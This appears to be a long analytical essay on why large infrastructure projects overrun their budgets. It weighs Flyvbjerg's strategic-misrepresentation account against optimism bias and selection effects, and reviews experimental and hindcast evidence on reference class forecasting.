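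The result depends on how many points the winning city loses for an overrun. If it loses fewer than 5, half the value of the metro, the low figure is always the better choice. Between 5 and 10, each city does best by copying its rival, so honesty lasts only if each expects it of the other. Above 10, a city should correct its forecast whatever its rival does. On this reasoning, the minor penalties Flyvbjerg found would change nothing, which explains why he wants much heavier ones. *Survival of the Un-fittest* and *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) both raise the possibility of suing forecasters for gross errors.

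A government can also change the game by making the grant depend less on the forecast. When the US government began funding rail lines in the 1960s, it ranked projects by projected ridership relative to cost. According to *Scaling the Summit* in Transfers Magazine, ridership forecasts became more accurate after the government gave them less weight, although it didn't make the change for that purpose. Voulgaris (2017) found that professionals' view of the forecasts' purpose had also shifted, from promoting projects to keeping the competition fair and then to informing local decisions. This is what we would expect from the game, but it doesn't isolate the effect of incentives, and Voulgaris attributes some of the improvement in cost estimates to a move towards more modest projects.

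The two cities in the game have equally good projects, so the ministry loses nothing whichever it chooses. In *Survival of the Un-fittest*, Flyvbjerg is more concerned with projects that differ in quality. Other things being equal, the projects that look best on paper are those whose promoters have most understated the costs and overstated the benefits, so they will have the worst cost overruns and benefit shortfalls.

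An uplift does little to solve this problem. Suppose one city honestly submits £400 million for a metro that will cost £400 million, and another submits £300 million for a metro that will cost £450 million. The ministry prefers the second bid. If it adds 40% to both, they become £560 million and £420 million, and it still prefers the second, because the same percentage increase can't change the order of the bids. The second city's budget is now nearly right, but the honest city's is £160 million too high. To get a smaller uplift, which Flyvbjerg's guidance allows, the honest city would have to prove that it estimates better than others.

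### Whether the method bypasses deception

Flyvbjerg's 2006 paper can seem contradictory. He recommends reference class forecasting because it goes straight to outcomes, bypassing both optimism bias and strategic misrepresentation. A few pages later, he says the method has low potential where strategic misrepresentation is the main cause of error.

Both statements can be true. Flyvbjerg means that the method bypasses deception by making the forecast more accurate if somebody applies it, but that its potential is low because deceitful promoters won't apply it. This is fairly clear from the paper, which says such managers would still need the method to be accurate but may not be interested in accuracy. He also expects national auditors and other independent reviewers to use it to check promoters' figures, so his pessimism is about promoters who are left to choose whether to use it.

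His claim about accuracy still needs qualifying, because the British uplift is a percentage of the promoter's base estimate and part of any new understatement remains after it is applied.

### Chains of principals and agents

Flyvbjerg's 2009 article with Garbuio and Lovallo explains why promoters might deceive. It uses an idea from economics in which a principal engages an agent to act on its behalf, as shareholders rely on a chief executive. The agent may deceive the principal when it has different goals and knows more than the principal does.

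A large public project has several principal-agent relationships, one above another. In the article's example, a local government wants to build a road tunnel under a city. Taxpayers are the principals of the state government, which should spend their money well but also wants to be re-elected. The local government is the agent of both the taxpayers and the state government. It has the best information about the tunnel, but it is competing with other projects for state money. It is also the principal of the planners it hires, who want to be hired again, and of the contractors, who want to win the tender.

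Contractors may bid less than the work will cost because they expect to charge for changes later. The article calls this the "winner's blessing", the reverse of the "winner's curse", in which a successful bidder pays too much. A low figure can therefore enter the budget at any level, and people further up may pass it on without knowing it is false.

The Sydney Opera House is the article's main example of a politician who knew the published budget was too low. Joe Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, announced a budget of 7 million Australian dollars and had construction begin in 1959, before the drawings or the funding were complete. An election was approaching, and he wanted the work to be too far advanced for a successor to stop. The building opened ten years late and cost 102 million dollars. The architect's son later said that the published budget had been an eighth of the real one,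 so the true overrun was about 100% and the rest was due to politics.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues list five conditions that make deception more likely:

- **Different interests.** The agent must want something the principal doesn't, such as a monument or a bigger department. Without this there is no conflict.
- **Unequal information.** The promoter knows things about the project that the approver can't easily find out.
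- **Different attitudes to risk.** If the approver is cautious, a promoter has to play down the risks to get a proposal through.
- **Different time horizons.** A large project commonly takes 10 to 15 years from the start of planning to opening, whereas an elected term is often four. The people who made the forecast have usually moved on by the time anyone can check it.
- **Unclear accountability.** When many people share responsibility for a failure, it is hard to hold any one of them to account.

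The outside view mainly reduces the promoter's information advantage. A ministry with records of 46 rail projects doesn't have to take a city's word for how far such projects overrun. It still may not know whether this city has understated its costs more than others did. The method doesn't change what promoters want, how long they will be in office or who pays for an overrun, so the article combines it with measures such as making promoters share the cost.

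### When to expect delusion and when deception

The article also gives two criteria for judging which problem is likelier. The first is the forecaster's opportunity to learn, meaning how often similar cases come up and how quickly and clearly the results arrive. The second is whether the forecaster's incentives match those of the people relying on the forecast.

| | Good chances to learn | Poor chances to learn |
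|---|---|---|
| **Incentives aligned** | Little bias: weather forecasters | Delusion: small entrepreneurs |
| **Incentives misaligned** | Deception: computer game companies | Both: rail lines, pioneering chemical plants |

Weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right, and they gain nothing by lying. Small entrepreneurs mostly own their businesses and bear the losses, so they have little reason to deceive themselves deliberately. Still, a third of them consider success certain, when more than 80% of such ventures fail. Computer game companies release many titles, so they should know how long one takes, but they keep announcing release dates and missing them. The article interprets this as a tactic to stop customers from buying a rival's game. Cities rarely build rail lines, and they compete for the money to build them. The article expects the largest errors in cases like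 this.

Chemical companies build both ordinary and pioneering plants under similar incentives, but their forecasts for the ordinary plants are more accurate. This is rough evidence that learning matters, since the companies get more practice with ordinary plants, although those plants also have fewer technical surprises.

The computer game example is weaker. Developers may miss release dates because software is hard to schedule, and the article gives no evidence that they privately expected later dates. If they did, the company would learn nothing new from an outside view, though the forecast could still help customers decide whether to wait.

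An approver can use the grid without judging anyone's honesty, by asking how often the promoter has built a similar project and what the promoter gains from a low estimate. A first-time entrepreneur risking their own savings may need only the statistics on similar businesses. The authors would also want to change the incentives for a city bidding for a grant.

### Where Flyvbjerg and Kahneman still disagree

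Kahneman and Flyvbjerg moved closer to agreement after 2003. By Flyvbjerg's account, Kahneman invited him to talks in Paris and New York, then asked to meet people who worked under political pressure. Flyvbjerg arranged an interview with senior officials of the Regional Plan Association, whose work includes forecasting for large infrastructure projects around New York. The two agreed that both kinds of bias affect real decisions, and that how much each matters depends on the stakes and the political pressure. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman wrote that errors in an initial budget "are not always innocent". Flyvbjerg gave psychology more weight in his later work.

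They also agree that past outcomes are a better guide than a promoter's unaided estimate. Flyvbjerg expects deliberate bias to predominate in large, politically important projects, but he and Kahneman could disagree about that and still recommend the same uplift. Their more important disagreement is whether an independent outside view is enough while the promoter still gains from a low figure. Kahneman told Park he thinks it reduces deliberate bias too. Flyvbjerg writes in *Survival of the Un-fittest* that better forecasting techniques "won't do" where managers don't want accuracy, and that others must change the incentives.

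Neither man proposed a test, but their arguments imply different results if a ministry imposes an uplift on promoters who don't want it. In the game of the two cities, the ministry adds 40% to both bids, so neither city has to fear correcting its forecast alone. But each can still gain by lowering its base estimate. If the cities don't do this, Kahneman is right that the ministry can ignore their motives. If they do, they compete as before, with lower estimates. The table shows both possibilities for a metro that will cost £420 million. The second column assumes, for illustration, that the city cuts its base estimate by a fifth.

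| | Promoter leaves the base estimate alone | Promoter cuts it by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Base estimate | £300m | £240m |
| Budget with a 40% uplift | £420m | £336m |
| Overrun against base estimate | 40% | 75% |
| Overrun against budget | None | 25% |

The overrun against the base estimate can help test the two arguments. If Kahneman is right, it should stay near its historical level after the ministry introduces the uplift, whether or not promoters compete for funds. If Flyvbjerg is right, it should rise, and most where competition is strongest. The predictions differ much less if the independent body also prepares the base estimate, because the promoter then has little opportunity to lower it.

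Overruns against the final budget are a poorer test, because a project can meet a generous budget by spending all of it. In 2006, Flyvbjerg warned that large reserves could weaken cost control, and cited the construction industry's saying that people spend reserves because they are there. A metro that could have cost £380 million might then use its full budget of £420 million, making the forecast look perfect.

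All of this assumes that the approver wants the truth. Wachs told the forecasters in 2009 that political leaders often know about the problem and use forecasts as political levers. He thought little could be done without a political consensus that something should be done. Cahill headed the government promoting the Opera House, so he would have had to enforce an outside view on his own government's project.

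## The case that most optimism is neither delusion nor deceit

Kahneman and Flyvbjerg disagree about why promoters underestimate costs, but both usually blame some kind of bias. Some construction researchers doubt this and attribute most overruns to ordinary error in pricing work that nobody can fully foresee. Economists add that approved projects would overrun even if estimates were honest and correct on average, because approvers favour projects that look cheap, and these are more likely to have been underestimated.

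### Scope, complexity and ordinary error

In a 2002 article, Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl examined 258 transport projects worth US$90 billion. They concluded that error could not explain the cost underestimates and that the best explanation was "strategic misrepresentation, that is, lying." The construction researchers Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) dismissed these findings as "fake news" and attributed overruns mainly to changes in scope and the complexity of large projects.

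A government usually approves a tram before engineers have finished designing it. The contractor may then hit an uncharted sewer, or the council may decide to add a branch to the hospital. If the approved budget was £200 million and the branch costs another £50 million, the project overruns by 25%, even if the estimate for the original line was exactly right.

Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, summarise later arguments by Love and others. These critics point out that estimators can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, and that anyone who assumes bias from the outset may be biased too. They also argue that large projects use teams of estimators, who may correct one another.

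The argument about teams is weaker than it looks, because averaging several people's guesses cancels their individual errors but not the ones they share. The members of Kahneman's textbook team guessed separately, yet every guess was years too short.

There is better evidence for pessimism. Love, Sing and colleagues (2019), in *The cost performance of transportation projects*, compared budgets, estimates, contract sums and final accounts for about US$14 billion of transport projects from one public authority in Hong Kong. They found that 47% of the projects deviated from the approved budget, and that the authority had overestimated the cost of some and underestimated the cost of others. The 47% figure doesn't show how large the deviations were or whether most went the same way, and it would be lower if the approved budgets already contained contingency.

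Ika, Pinto and Love (2022), in *Moving Beyond the Planning Fallacy*, tried to end the argument by combining the explanations. They joined the planning fallacy, which they use to cover both deliberate understatement and sincere error, with the economist Albert Hirschman's Hiding Hand. Hirschman thought that planners who underestimate a project's difficulties take on work they would otherwise avoid, and then find creative ways to solve the problems. The combined theory, the "Fifth Hand", allows for both patterns. It was still untested when *Exploring and Advancing the Fifth Hand Principle of Project Behavior* applied it to a single project at the Danish tax authority. A theory that permits any mixture of bias and error is hard to refute unless it also predicts which mixture to expect, and approvers need that prediction to use the theory.

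### Why Flyvbjerg still calls it bias

Flyvbjerg replied with thirteen co-authors, including Lovallo, in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar et al., 2018). They accept that scope changes, bad weather and difficult ground raise costs, but deny that these are root causes, because planners know such things happen and keep leaving too little money for them. In their view, bias leads planners to underestimate the scope, and the missing scope turns up as changes during construction, which produce the overrun.

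Part of this dispute is about what counts as bias. If any regular shortfall is evidence of it, then no finding about scope changes could count against Flyvbjerg. The hospital branch is a difficult case for that definition because the council chose to add it, and the original estimate hadn't misled the council about the line it approved. An approver should leave the branch out when judging the estimator's work, but include it when predicting what the city will end up spending, because cities often add branches.

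Flyvbjerg and his co-authors also argue, without relying on definitions, that if the errors were honest, overestimates should be about as common as underestimates. In the 2002 data, 86% of projects overran, the average overrun across the whole sample was 28%, and a statistical test rejected an even split (p < 0.001). They also repeat the argument from Flyvbjerg's 2003 letter that forecasters making honest errors would have learned from them, now with data covering 86 years. They add that Love's own earlier sample contradicts his theory, since 55 of its 58 Australian projects overran.

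Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui expect estimates to improve as more information becomes available. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think that a more detailed inside view encourages more optimism, and compare relying on added detail to hoping to beat a casino by learning more about how gambling works. They would keep the detailed estimate for managing the work and use past overruns to correct the total.

### What each side measured

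The two sides measure cost overruns from different dates. Flyvbjerg uses the budget at the decision to build, because he wants to know whether the people who approved a project were well informed. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer the budget when the contract is awarded, which is usually higher because planners have had time to revise it. Overruns measured from the later date are therefore smaller on average. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept the later date for judging contractors.

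| Projects | Measured from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 258 transport projects in 20 countries (Flyvbjerg) | Decision to build | 86% overran; mean 28% |
| 58 Australian transport projects (Love) | Contract award | 95% overran |
| 542 Australian transport projects (Grattan Institute) | Contract award | 34% overran; mean 24% |
| Hong Kong transport projects worth US$14 billion (Love) | Approved budget | 47% deviated, in both directions |
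| 228 Swedish road projects (Chapman) | Proposal to start construction | Median overrun 2.7% |
| 96 Swedish rail projects (Chapman) | Proposal to start construction | Median underrun 1.8% |

The date doesn't explain everything, since Love's 58 projects overran more often than Flyvbjerg's despite the later baseline.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui cited the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, for the claim that most Australian projects finish close to their announced costs. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the institute had no early cost data for 68% of its projects and assumed that none of those had overrun early on. It also removed 56 projects as outliers because their overruns exceeded the largest in a smaller sample of 51 projects that it had collected by hand. In that sample, 65% of projects overran, by an average of 52%.

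Chapman (2024), in *Revisiting Project Delivery Performance*, used public records of almost every sizeable road project that the Swedish Transport Administration completed between 1998 and 2022, and of rail projects from 2005. This coverage makes the Swedish figures harder to dismiss, because nobody could choose which projects to disclose. Flyvbjerg's sample includes only projects with usable data, and his sources often insist on confidentiality, so other researchers can't easily check it. He argues that managers of the worst projects are the most likely to withhold data, which would mean that his figures understate the problem.

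Chapman's figures are medians and Flyvbjerg's 28% is a mean, so they aren't directly comparable. Chapman also measures overruns from the cost in the proposal to begin construction, after planning. Flyvbjerg's method likewise starts from the formal decision to build, but Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede that the real decision often comes much earlier and that overruns measured from it are typically much larger. Sweden may also be unusual because it has little corruption and a long-established transport agency.

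Even so, the Swedish record counts against any claim that bias is universal. Adding Flyvbjerg's 2004 P50 uplift of 15% to a typical Swedish road budget would have made it about 12% too high. Flyvbjerg's data show that governments approved many large projects on estimates that were too low, but not why. Cantarelli and colleagues judge the science on bias "far from settled". Their team includes people from both camps, as Cantarelli signed the 2018 reply and Pinto developed the combined theory with Ika and Love.

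### How honest estimates produce overruns

Economists had identified a flaw in Flyvbjerg's symmetry argument before he repeated the argument in 2018. Honest errors should balance out across all proposed projects, but researchers see final costs only for the approved ones.

Suppose a ministry has ten candidate metro lines, each of which would really cost 100. An honest estimator prices each line, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between 80 and 120. The ministry picks the line with the lowest estimate. The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the winning estimate averages

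100 − 1.54 × 20 ≈ 69

The line then costs 100, an overrun of about 45%, although nobody was hopeful or dishonest. The ministry avoids an overrun only if all ten estimates are at or above 100, which happens about once in 1,024 times. The honest estimators in this example would fail Flyvbjerg's test of symmetry by a wider margin than the real estimators he studied.

The overrun grows with the number of candidates and with the size of the errors.

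| Candidates | Average winning estimate (SD 20) | Overrun (SD 20) | Overrun (SD 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 83 | 20% | 9% |
| 10 | 69 | 45% | 18% |
| 30 | 59 | 69% | 26% |

Harrison and March (1984), in *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises*, showed that people in organisations who choose the option with the best estimate should expect disappointment even when the estimates are unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It resembles the winner's curse at auctions.

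Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, applied the argument to transport. They assumed that forecasts of projects' payoffs are unbiased across all candidates, and that a higher forecast makes a project more likely to be approved, though other considerations can also affect the decision. They proved that forecasts for the approved projects then exceed their true payoffs on average, so the forecasts look too optimistic.

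To see how large the effect could be, they used 461 road and rail schemes that had competed for a place in Sweden's 2010–2021 transport plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random errors and selected the 100 schemes with the highest estimated ratio of benefits to costs. Errors with a standard deviation of 30% produced average cost overruns and benefit overestimates of about 15%, and errors of 50% produced about 30%. The effect was greater when the schemes were selected from a larger pool. When only one scheme in ten was selected and the errors were 40%, costs overran by almost 40%. Average overruns in 21 earlier studies ranged from zero to 50%, so selection alone could produce overruns of the observed size.

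### How much selection can explain

Selection could also explain some of the facts that Flyvbjerg attributes to bias. Rail promoters compete for grants more than road builders do, and rail overruns are larger. Stronger competition would increase overruns if promoters were lying, but also if they were honest, because the winner would come from a larger field. American ridership forecasts improved after the federal government gave them less weight in choosing projects. Planners may have had less reason to exaggerate, or the government may have stopped favouring forecasts that happened to be too high.

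The selection effect also makes the lack of learning over 86 years less puzzling. If all ten honest estimators responded to past overruns by raising their figures by 45%, the ministry would still pick the same line, and the nine losing estimates would be far too high. Estimators can reduce the selection effect only by making smaller errors. Flyvbjerg can fairly ask why better data and models haven't reduced those errors.

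Selection probably explains only part of the average overrun. When the ministry chooses 100 schemes from 461, honest estimates would need errors with a standard deviation of nearly 50% to produce Flyvbjerg's average overrun of 28%. About a third of the estimates would then be wrong by a factor of more than 1.6, which is a lot for a project that is ready for approval. Smaller errors would be enough if competition were fiercer, but a city choosing a metro line rarely has ten equally good candidates.

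Approvers must also give the estimates some weight. Eliasson and Fosgerau report that some studies found benefit-cost ratios influenced which projects were chosen, while others found little or no influence. But they argue that estimated cost almost always matters because money is scarce, and that planners abandon many ideas based on rough figures before any forecast is published.

Selection should make approved projects deliver smaller benefits than forecast, but Chapman's Swedish roads typically returned 160 kronor in net benefits for every 100 spent, against a forecast of 60. The theory is easier to reconcile with Sweden's low cost overruns. If planners price schemes again after choosing them for the national plan but before construction, the new estimates remove much of the chance underestimation that helped get them chosen.

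Eliasson and Fosgerau acknowledge substantial evidence that promoters sometimes deceive, and say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion. Their theory makes the testable prediction that, among finished projects, forecasts should be most inflated for those with the lowest true payoffs. But deceit would probably produce the same pattern, since the promoter of a bad project has more to hide. The most direct test would also compare estimates with true costs for rejected projects, but nobody can observe what those projects would have cost.

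### What selection does to the correction

An uplift based on past approved projects corrects for selection even if nobody knows it occurred. If the ministry has always chosen the lowest of ten estimates, and its past projects overran by about 45% on average, adding 45% to the next winning estimate of 69 gives a budget of 100, which is right on average. Kahneman and Lovallo's claim that the outside view works whatever the cause therefore holds even when the cause involves no bias.

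The 45% uplift is right only for the winner. The nine losing estimates average about 103, and the uplift would raise that average to about 150. Suppose each line would bring benefits worth 120. A ministry that added the uplift to every candidate and rejected any that cost more than its benefits would probably reject most of the losers, although all of them were worth building. Eliasson and Fosgerau think uplifts are mainly useful for planning total spending, and improve the choice of projects only where different types of project have different known biases.

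The correction also goes wrong when the ministry changes how it chooses projects. The table shows the old 45% uplift applied to a winning project whose true cost is still 100.

| What changes | Average winning estimate | Budget with 45% uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69 | 100 |
| The ministry ignores cost when choosing | 100 | 145 |
| Thirty lines compete instead of ten | 59 | 86 |
| Errors fall by half | 85 | 123 |

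Changes like these may be a response to the overruns. A ministry embarrassed by its record might demand a higher ratio of benefits to costs. Eliasson and Fosgerau proved that a higher threshold increases the selection effect, because a project then needs a luckier forecast to pass. The projects that pass are better on average, but their overruns are larger, so an uplift calculated from earlier projects would be too small.

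Smith and Winkler's remedy adjusts each estimate before the ministry compares them, by pulling it towards the average for its class as Kahneman and Tversky did with the editor's sales forecast. Suppose the true costs of the ten lines also vary, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The errors vary by the same amount, so only half the variation among the estimates reflects real differences in cost, and the forecaster should halve each estimate's distance from 100. The lowest estimate now averages about 56, which becomes

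100 + 0.5 × (56 − 100) = 78

The chosen line does cost 78 on average. The ministry has picked a line that is cheaper than most, even though it overruns its estimate by 39%. The halving remains correct whether three lines compete or thirty. But it relies on honest estimates, and a promoter who deliberately submits 56 for a line that will cost 100 also gets a forecast of 78.

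## Whether honest forecasters become more accurate

The outside view depends on honest estimates, so it should at least work when forecasters are honest. Psychologists have mostly tested it on honest forecasters, usually students predicting their own work, who gain little by sounding optimistic. Construction researchers have tested it by applying it to the recorded estimates of finished projects.

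Lovallo and Kahneman's *Delusions of Success* describes one of the simplest experiments, which Flyvbjerg retells. Researchers asked students entering a college to rate their future academic performance against others in their major. On average they expected to beat 84% of their peers, though the average student can beat only about half. The researchers first asked another group of entrants about their own and their peers' entrance scores, then asked for the same forecast. That group's average rating was 20% lower, even though both groups already knew the scores and the question only reminded the second group of them.

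The students who thought about the scores still expected to beat roughly two-thirds of their peers, and Flyvbjerg gives no sample size. The experiment shows that optimism fell, but it doesn't show that the forecasts became more accurate. If every student had answered 50%, the average would have been right, and the answers would have told a dean nothing about who was going to do well. Forecasts can miss because they all lean the same way, which is bias, or because they scatter. For any set of forecasts,

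average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

Suppose a ministry's estimates are too low by 30 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The typical error is √(30² + 20²), or 36 points. Adding 30 points to every estimate removes the bias and cuts the typical error to 20. If the estimates are only 3 points too low on average, the typical error starts at 20.2, and removing the bias barely changes it. The outside view should therefore help most where forecasters share a large bias in the same direction.

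### Remembering late work is not enough

Roger Buehler and his co-authors ran the best-known experiments on how people predict their own work. In the first study in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), 37 psychology students predicted when they would hand in their honours theses. Four had still not finished when the records ended. The others predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Their predictions were off by an average of 22.6 days, whether early or late, so nearly all of the error came from underestimating the time needed.

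The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as possible. Fewer than half finished by that date. These worst-case forecasts were only 6.9 days too early on average, but the average miss in either direction was 23.2 days, no better than before. Some students had now guessed too late, while others were still guessing too early.

A student who imagines the worst is still taking an inside view, because they are thinking about their own thesis and not about earlier ones. Another inside-view remedy asks students to list reasons why they might do poorly in an exam. Sanna and Schwarz reported in 2004 that this overcame both overconfidence and the planning fallacy, but Munnich, Ortega and colleagues failed to replicate the result in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (2018).

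Buehler and colleagues then tested the effect of recalling past experience. They gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due within one or two weeks. The computer secretly recorded when each student finished. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first described how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments, and were asked to keep this in mind when predicting. A "linked" group described the same history, worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern, and wrote a plausible story, based on past experience, of how that would happen.

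| | No reminder | Recalled past work | Recalled and linked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted days | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual days | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Finished by the predicted time | 29% | 38% | 60% |
| Average miss, early or late (days) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Recalling past experience did not by itself reduce students' optimism. Those who had just written that they usually finish about a day before a deadline still predicted an early finish, much as Seymour Fox wrote down two years for a textbook. Linking the history to the task removed the optimism, but the average miss stayed the same. If two students will both take seven days and both predict five, the bias is two days and so is the average miss. If one of them changes the prediction to nine, the bias disappears but the average miss is still two days.

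The linked group didn't forecast from their records either. Students' usual finishing times had no significant correlation with their predictions, and only one in eight mentioned the past when listing their thoughts. On average, the students remembered finishing 1.3 days before a deadline. If they had simply applied that figure, they would have predicted about 5.7 days for the one-week deadline and 12.7 for the two-week one. They actually took 4.3 and 9.1. Forecasts based only on past finishing times would therefore have been too late by about two and a half days on average, a bigger error than the optimism they were meant to correct. This may be because students remember their close calls best, or because a one-hour tutorial is easier to finish early than most assignments.

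People also find reasons to set their own history aside. Students who finished the tutorial late gave causes that were more temporary and more specific to that assignment than the causes given by students who finished on time. In a separate study, students who predicted how long other people's work would take made more use of past experience and overestimated the time. An outsider seems readier to take the outside view than the person doing the work, but may rely on it too much.

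Figures about strangers can be easy to ignore. Collins's *The outside view* summarises a 2004 experiment by Freymuth and Ronan, who asked people to choose a treatment for a fictitious disease. When a treatment with a 90% success rate came with a story about a patient who did well, 90% of participants chose it, but only 39% did when the story was about a patient who did badly. For a treatment with a 30% success rate, 78% chose it after the good story and 7% after the bad one. A project team's own plan is a more vivid story than these, so the team may ignore figures about other projects too.

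### A more structured procedure

The closest thing to a replication of the linking experiment is Friesdorf's (2020) dissertation, *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, which Buehler supervised. Its first two studies, with 322 people in total, again found that reminders were not enough, since asking people how late they usually finish relative to their own predictions didn't lead them to predict later dates for a current project.

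Four further studies, with 1,425 participants, used a version of reference class forecasting. Each participant named a real project with a deadline. Those in the reference class groups listed several similar projects from their past, recalled how many days early or late each had finished, and then made a forecast. In some versions they also saw the average of those figures and were told to use it. Friesdorf contacted participants again after their deadlines.

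The procedure made predictions less optimistic in three of the four studies and eliminated the bias in two. Across the last three studies, it moved predictions about three-quarters of a day later and reduced the bias by about half a day. In one of those three, a programming error lost the predictions from two of the six groups, and the remaining groups showed only weak effects.

The last study, of 484 American adults, is the most informative about accuracy. People who simply made a prediction expected to finish 1.76 days before the deadline, while those who used the procedure expected to finish 0.59 days before it. Among the participants whom Friesdorf could follow up, the comparison groups finished on average 0.44 days later than they had predicted, and the reference class groups 0.42 days earlier. The procedure turned a small optimistic bias into a pessimistic one of about the same size.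 An approver would also want predictions to track outcomes, but in the group that went through every step the correlation between the two was only 0.09, against 0.33 to 0.50 in the other groups. That figure is rough, because the group had only about 45 people.

Friesdorf suspects that people made a rough adjustment without calculating anything from their records. They may also have guessed what the researcher was hoping for. One comparison group made a prediction and was then simply asked for a final one. Its results fell between those of the plain predictors and the reference class groups.

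The participants relied on memory, which was a poor record. Those in the last study remembered finishing past projects only a quarter of a day late on average, and the students in the study before it remembered finishing early, so a reference class drawn from their memories had almost no overrun to correct. A ministry with 172 road schemes on file doesn't have this problem, and it can apply the uplift itself whether or not its engineers think the figures are relevant.

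### Investors and films

Private-equity investors, who buy stakes in companies and sell them later, are closer to the managers who approve projects. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, found that forming a reference class of past cases worked better for investment decisions than relying on a few familiar ones. Both methods used past deals, so the advantage came from looking at more of them. McKinsey Quarterly also reports that private-equity teams forecast more accurately with the outside view.

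The same paper reports forecasts of film revenues. In an interview with McKinsey, Lovallo explained that raters saw only a film's poster and a one- or two-line description, then judged how similar it was to each of 40 other films. Those ratings were used to forecast its US box-office takings. Weighting the reference class by similarity in this way produced better forecasts than regression, which fits an equation to past films. The raters, who had no film of their own to sell, did not estimate what the new film would earn, so their hopes for it had little chance to affect the forecast.

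Honest executives can still go wrong by following the published instructions. Collins reproduces the five steps from *Delusions of Success*, which end with a worked example. An executive's intuition is that a film will sell $95 million of tickets, similar films average $40 million, and the correlation between such intuitions and results is 0.6. The article calculates

95 + 0.6 × (40 − 95) = $62 million

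Kahneman and Tversky's original formula starts from the class average and gives 40 + 0.6 × (95 − 40), or $73 million. The article's version shrinks the estimate by the wrong amount. Under it, an executive with perfect foresight (a correlation of 1) would have to replace the $95 million forecast with $40 million, while one whose forecasts had no correlation with outcomes would keep the $95 million. The two formulas agree only when the correlation is 0.5.

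### Replaying finished projects

The experiments test whether people will use past results when prompted, while a hindcast tests whether applying them improves the forecast, usually by comparing the original and uplifted estimates with the final cost.

Most of this work concerns construction. The findings below come from Cantarelli and colleagues' review of 61 articles on reference class forecasting published between 2001 and 2025. They concluded that the evidence reflects "a generally positive response, though with some important caveats".

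| Finished projects | Compared with | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| 420 Turkish public buildings, estimates made before design | Linear regression and a related statistical method | Reference class forecasting |
| The same buildings, estimates made after design | The same methods | The statistical methods |
| 23 construction projects | Earned value management, Monte Carlo simulation | Reference class forecasting |
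| Public social housing | Contract sums | Reference class forecasting, at P50 |
| Offshore oil and gas megaprojects | Conventional forecasts | Reference class forecasting with machine learning |
| 110 Icelandic transport projects | The road agency's own method | No clear gain |
| Saudi infrastructure projects | A contingency model built from a survey of managers | The contingency model |

Bayram and Al-Jibouri's Turkish studies are among the largest. Before a building is designed, an estimator can only multiply its floor area by a standard cost per square metre. At that stage, the reference class gave the best forecasts. Once there were drawings to price, linear regression did better. In a later study of 369 buildings, the same researchers found that pricing the detailed drawings was no more accurate than using the floor area, and that adding an uplift improved the floor-area estimates considerably.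 This supports Flyvbjerg's view that more detail doesn't make an estimate more realistic, at least for public buildings in Turkey.

Batselier and Vanhoucke compared the outside view with two standard tools. Monte Carlo simulation draws random costs for each part of a project thousands of times to estimate the likely range of the total. Earned value management projects the final cost from the money spent and the work done so far. Batselier and Vanhoucke first applied the outside view to one construction project, using four reference classes that narrowed from construction in general to the finishing of offices. It outperformed the other tools only when the class was similar enough to the project. They then tested 23 completed projects, and the outside view was more accurate and more stable than the other tools and gave a good forecast earlier. However, earned value management needs work in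 progress, so outperforming it is only weak evidence about the forecast an approver sees before anything has been built.

In oil and gas, Nesvold and Bratvold also found that outside-view forecasts had smaller errors than conventional ones. Natarajan improved forecasts for offshore megaprojects by combining the reference class with a machine-learning method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the last, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the outside view.

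Several of the favourable results each concern a single famous project. Researchers have found that uplifts would have brought estimates closer to the final cost for the Stuttgart 21 railway in Germany, the Bujagali dam in Uganda and the Hangzhou Bay Bridge in China, where they based the uplift on 30 long Chinese bridges. These tests are easy to pass because researchers tend to choose projects notorious for overrunning, so almost any uplift will look good. If a project was estimated at 100 and cost 150, for example, any uplift between zero and 100% gives a closer figure than the original estimate.

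New methods also tend to do well in the papers that propose them. Allahaim, Liu and Kong developed the Saudi contingency model that left smaller overruns than reference class forecasting. Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic found that pricing risks individually could be more accurate than combining reference class forecasting with a fixed contingency, but their sample was small.

Bordley's work suggests that the choice between inside and outside views may be a false one. He combined a reference class with a forecast from a model of the project itself, and the result had a smaller error than either alone. His test used simulated decisions, but the reason is general. Suppose an engineers' estimate is right on average with a standard deviation of 20, a reference class forecast is right on average with a standard deviation of 30, and their errors are unrelated. The best mixture gives the engineers 69% of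 the weight and has a standard deviation of

1 / √(1/20² + 1/30²) ≈ 17

That weight is justified only if the engineers' estimate is unbiased. If the estimate is 40% too low, more than half of the understatement remains in the combined forecast, so someone has to correct the estimate first.

### Where the correction adds little

Fridgeirsson examined the 110 Icelandic transport projects and saw no urgent need for the road agency to change its method, which relied on its own past data. The agency's estimates were already fairly accurate, so there was little bias to remove. The same would be true of the Swedish road schemes that Chapman studied, which had a median overrun of 2.7%. Both results are evidence against borrowing another country's uplift, but not against outside-view forecasting, because an agency that checks its estimates against its own record is already taking an outside view.

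Walczak and Majchrzak found that the method worked for large chemical projects of a similar kind but not for a varied collection of smaller ones. It was also less practical for small companies that handle only a few types of project. This matters because many of the investments that a company's headquarters approves are more like the small, varied group.

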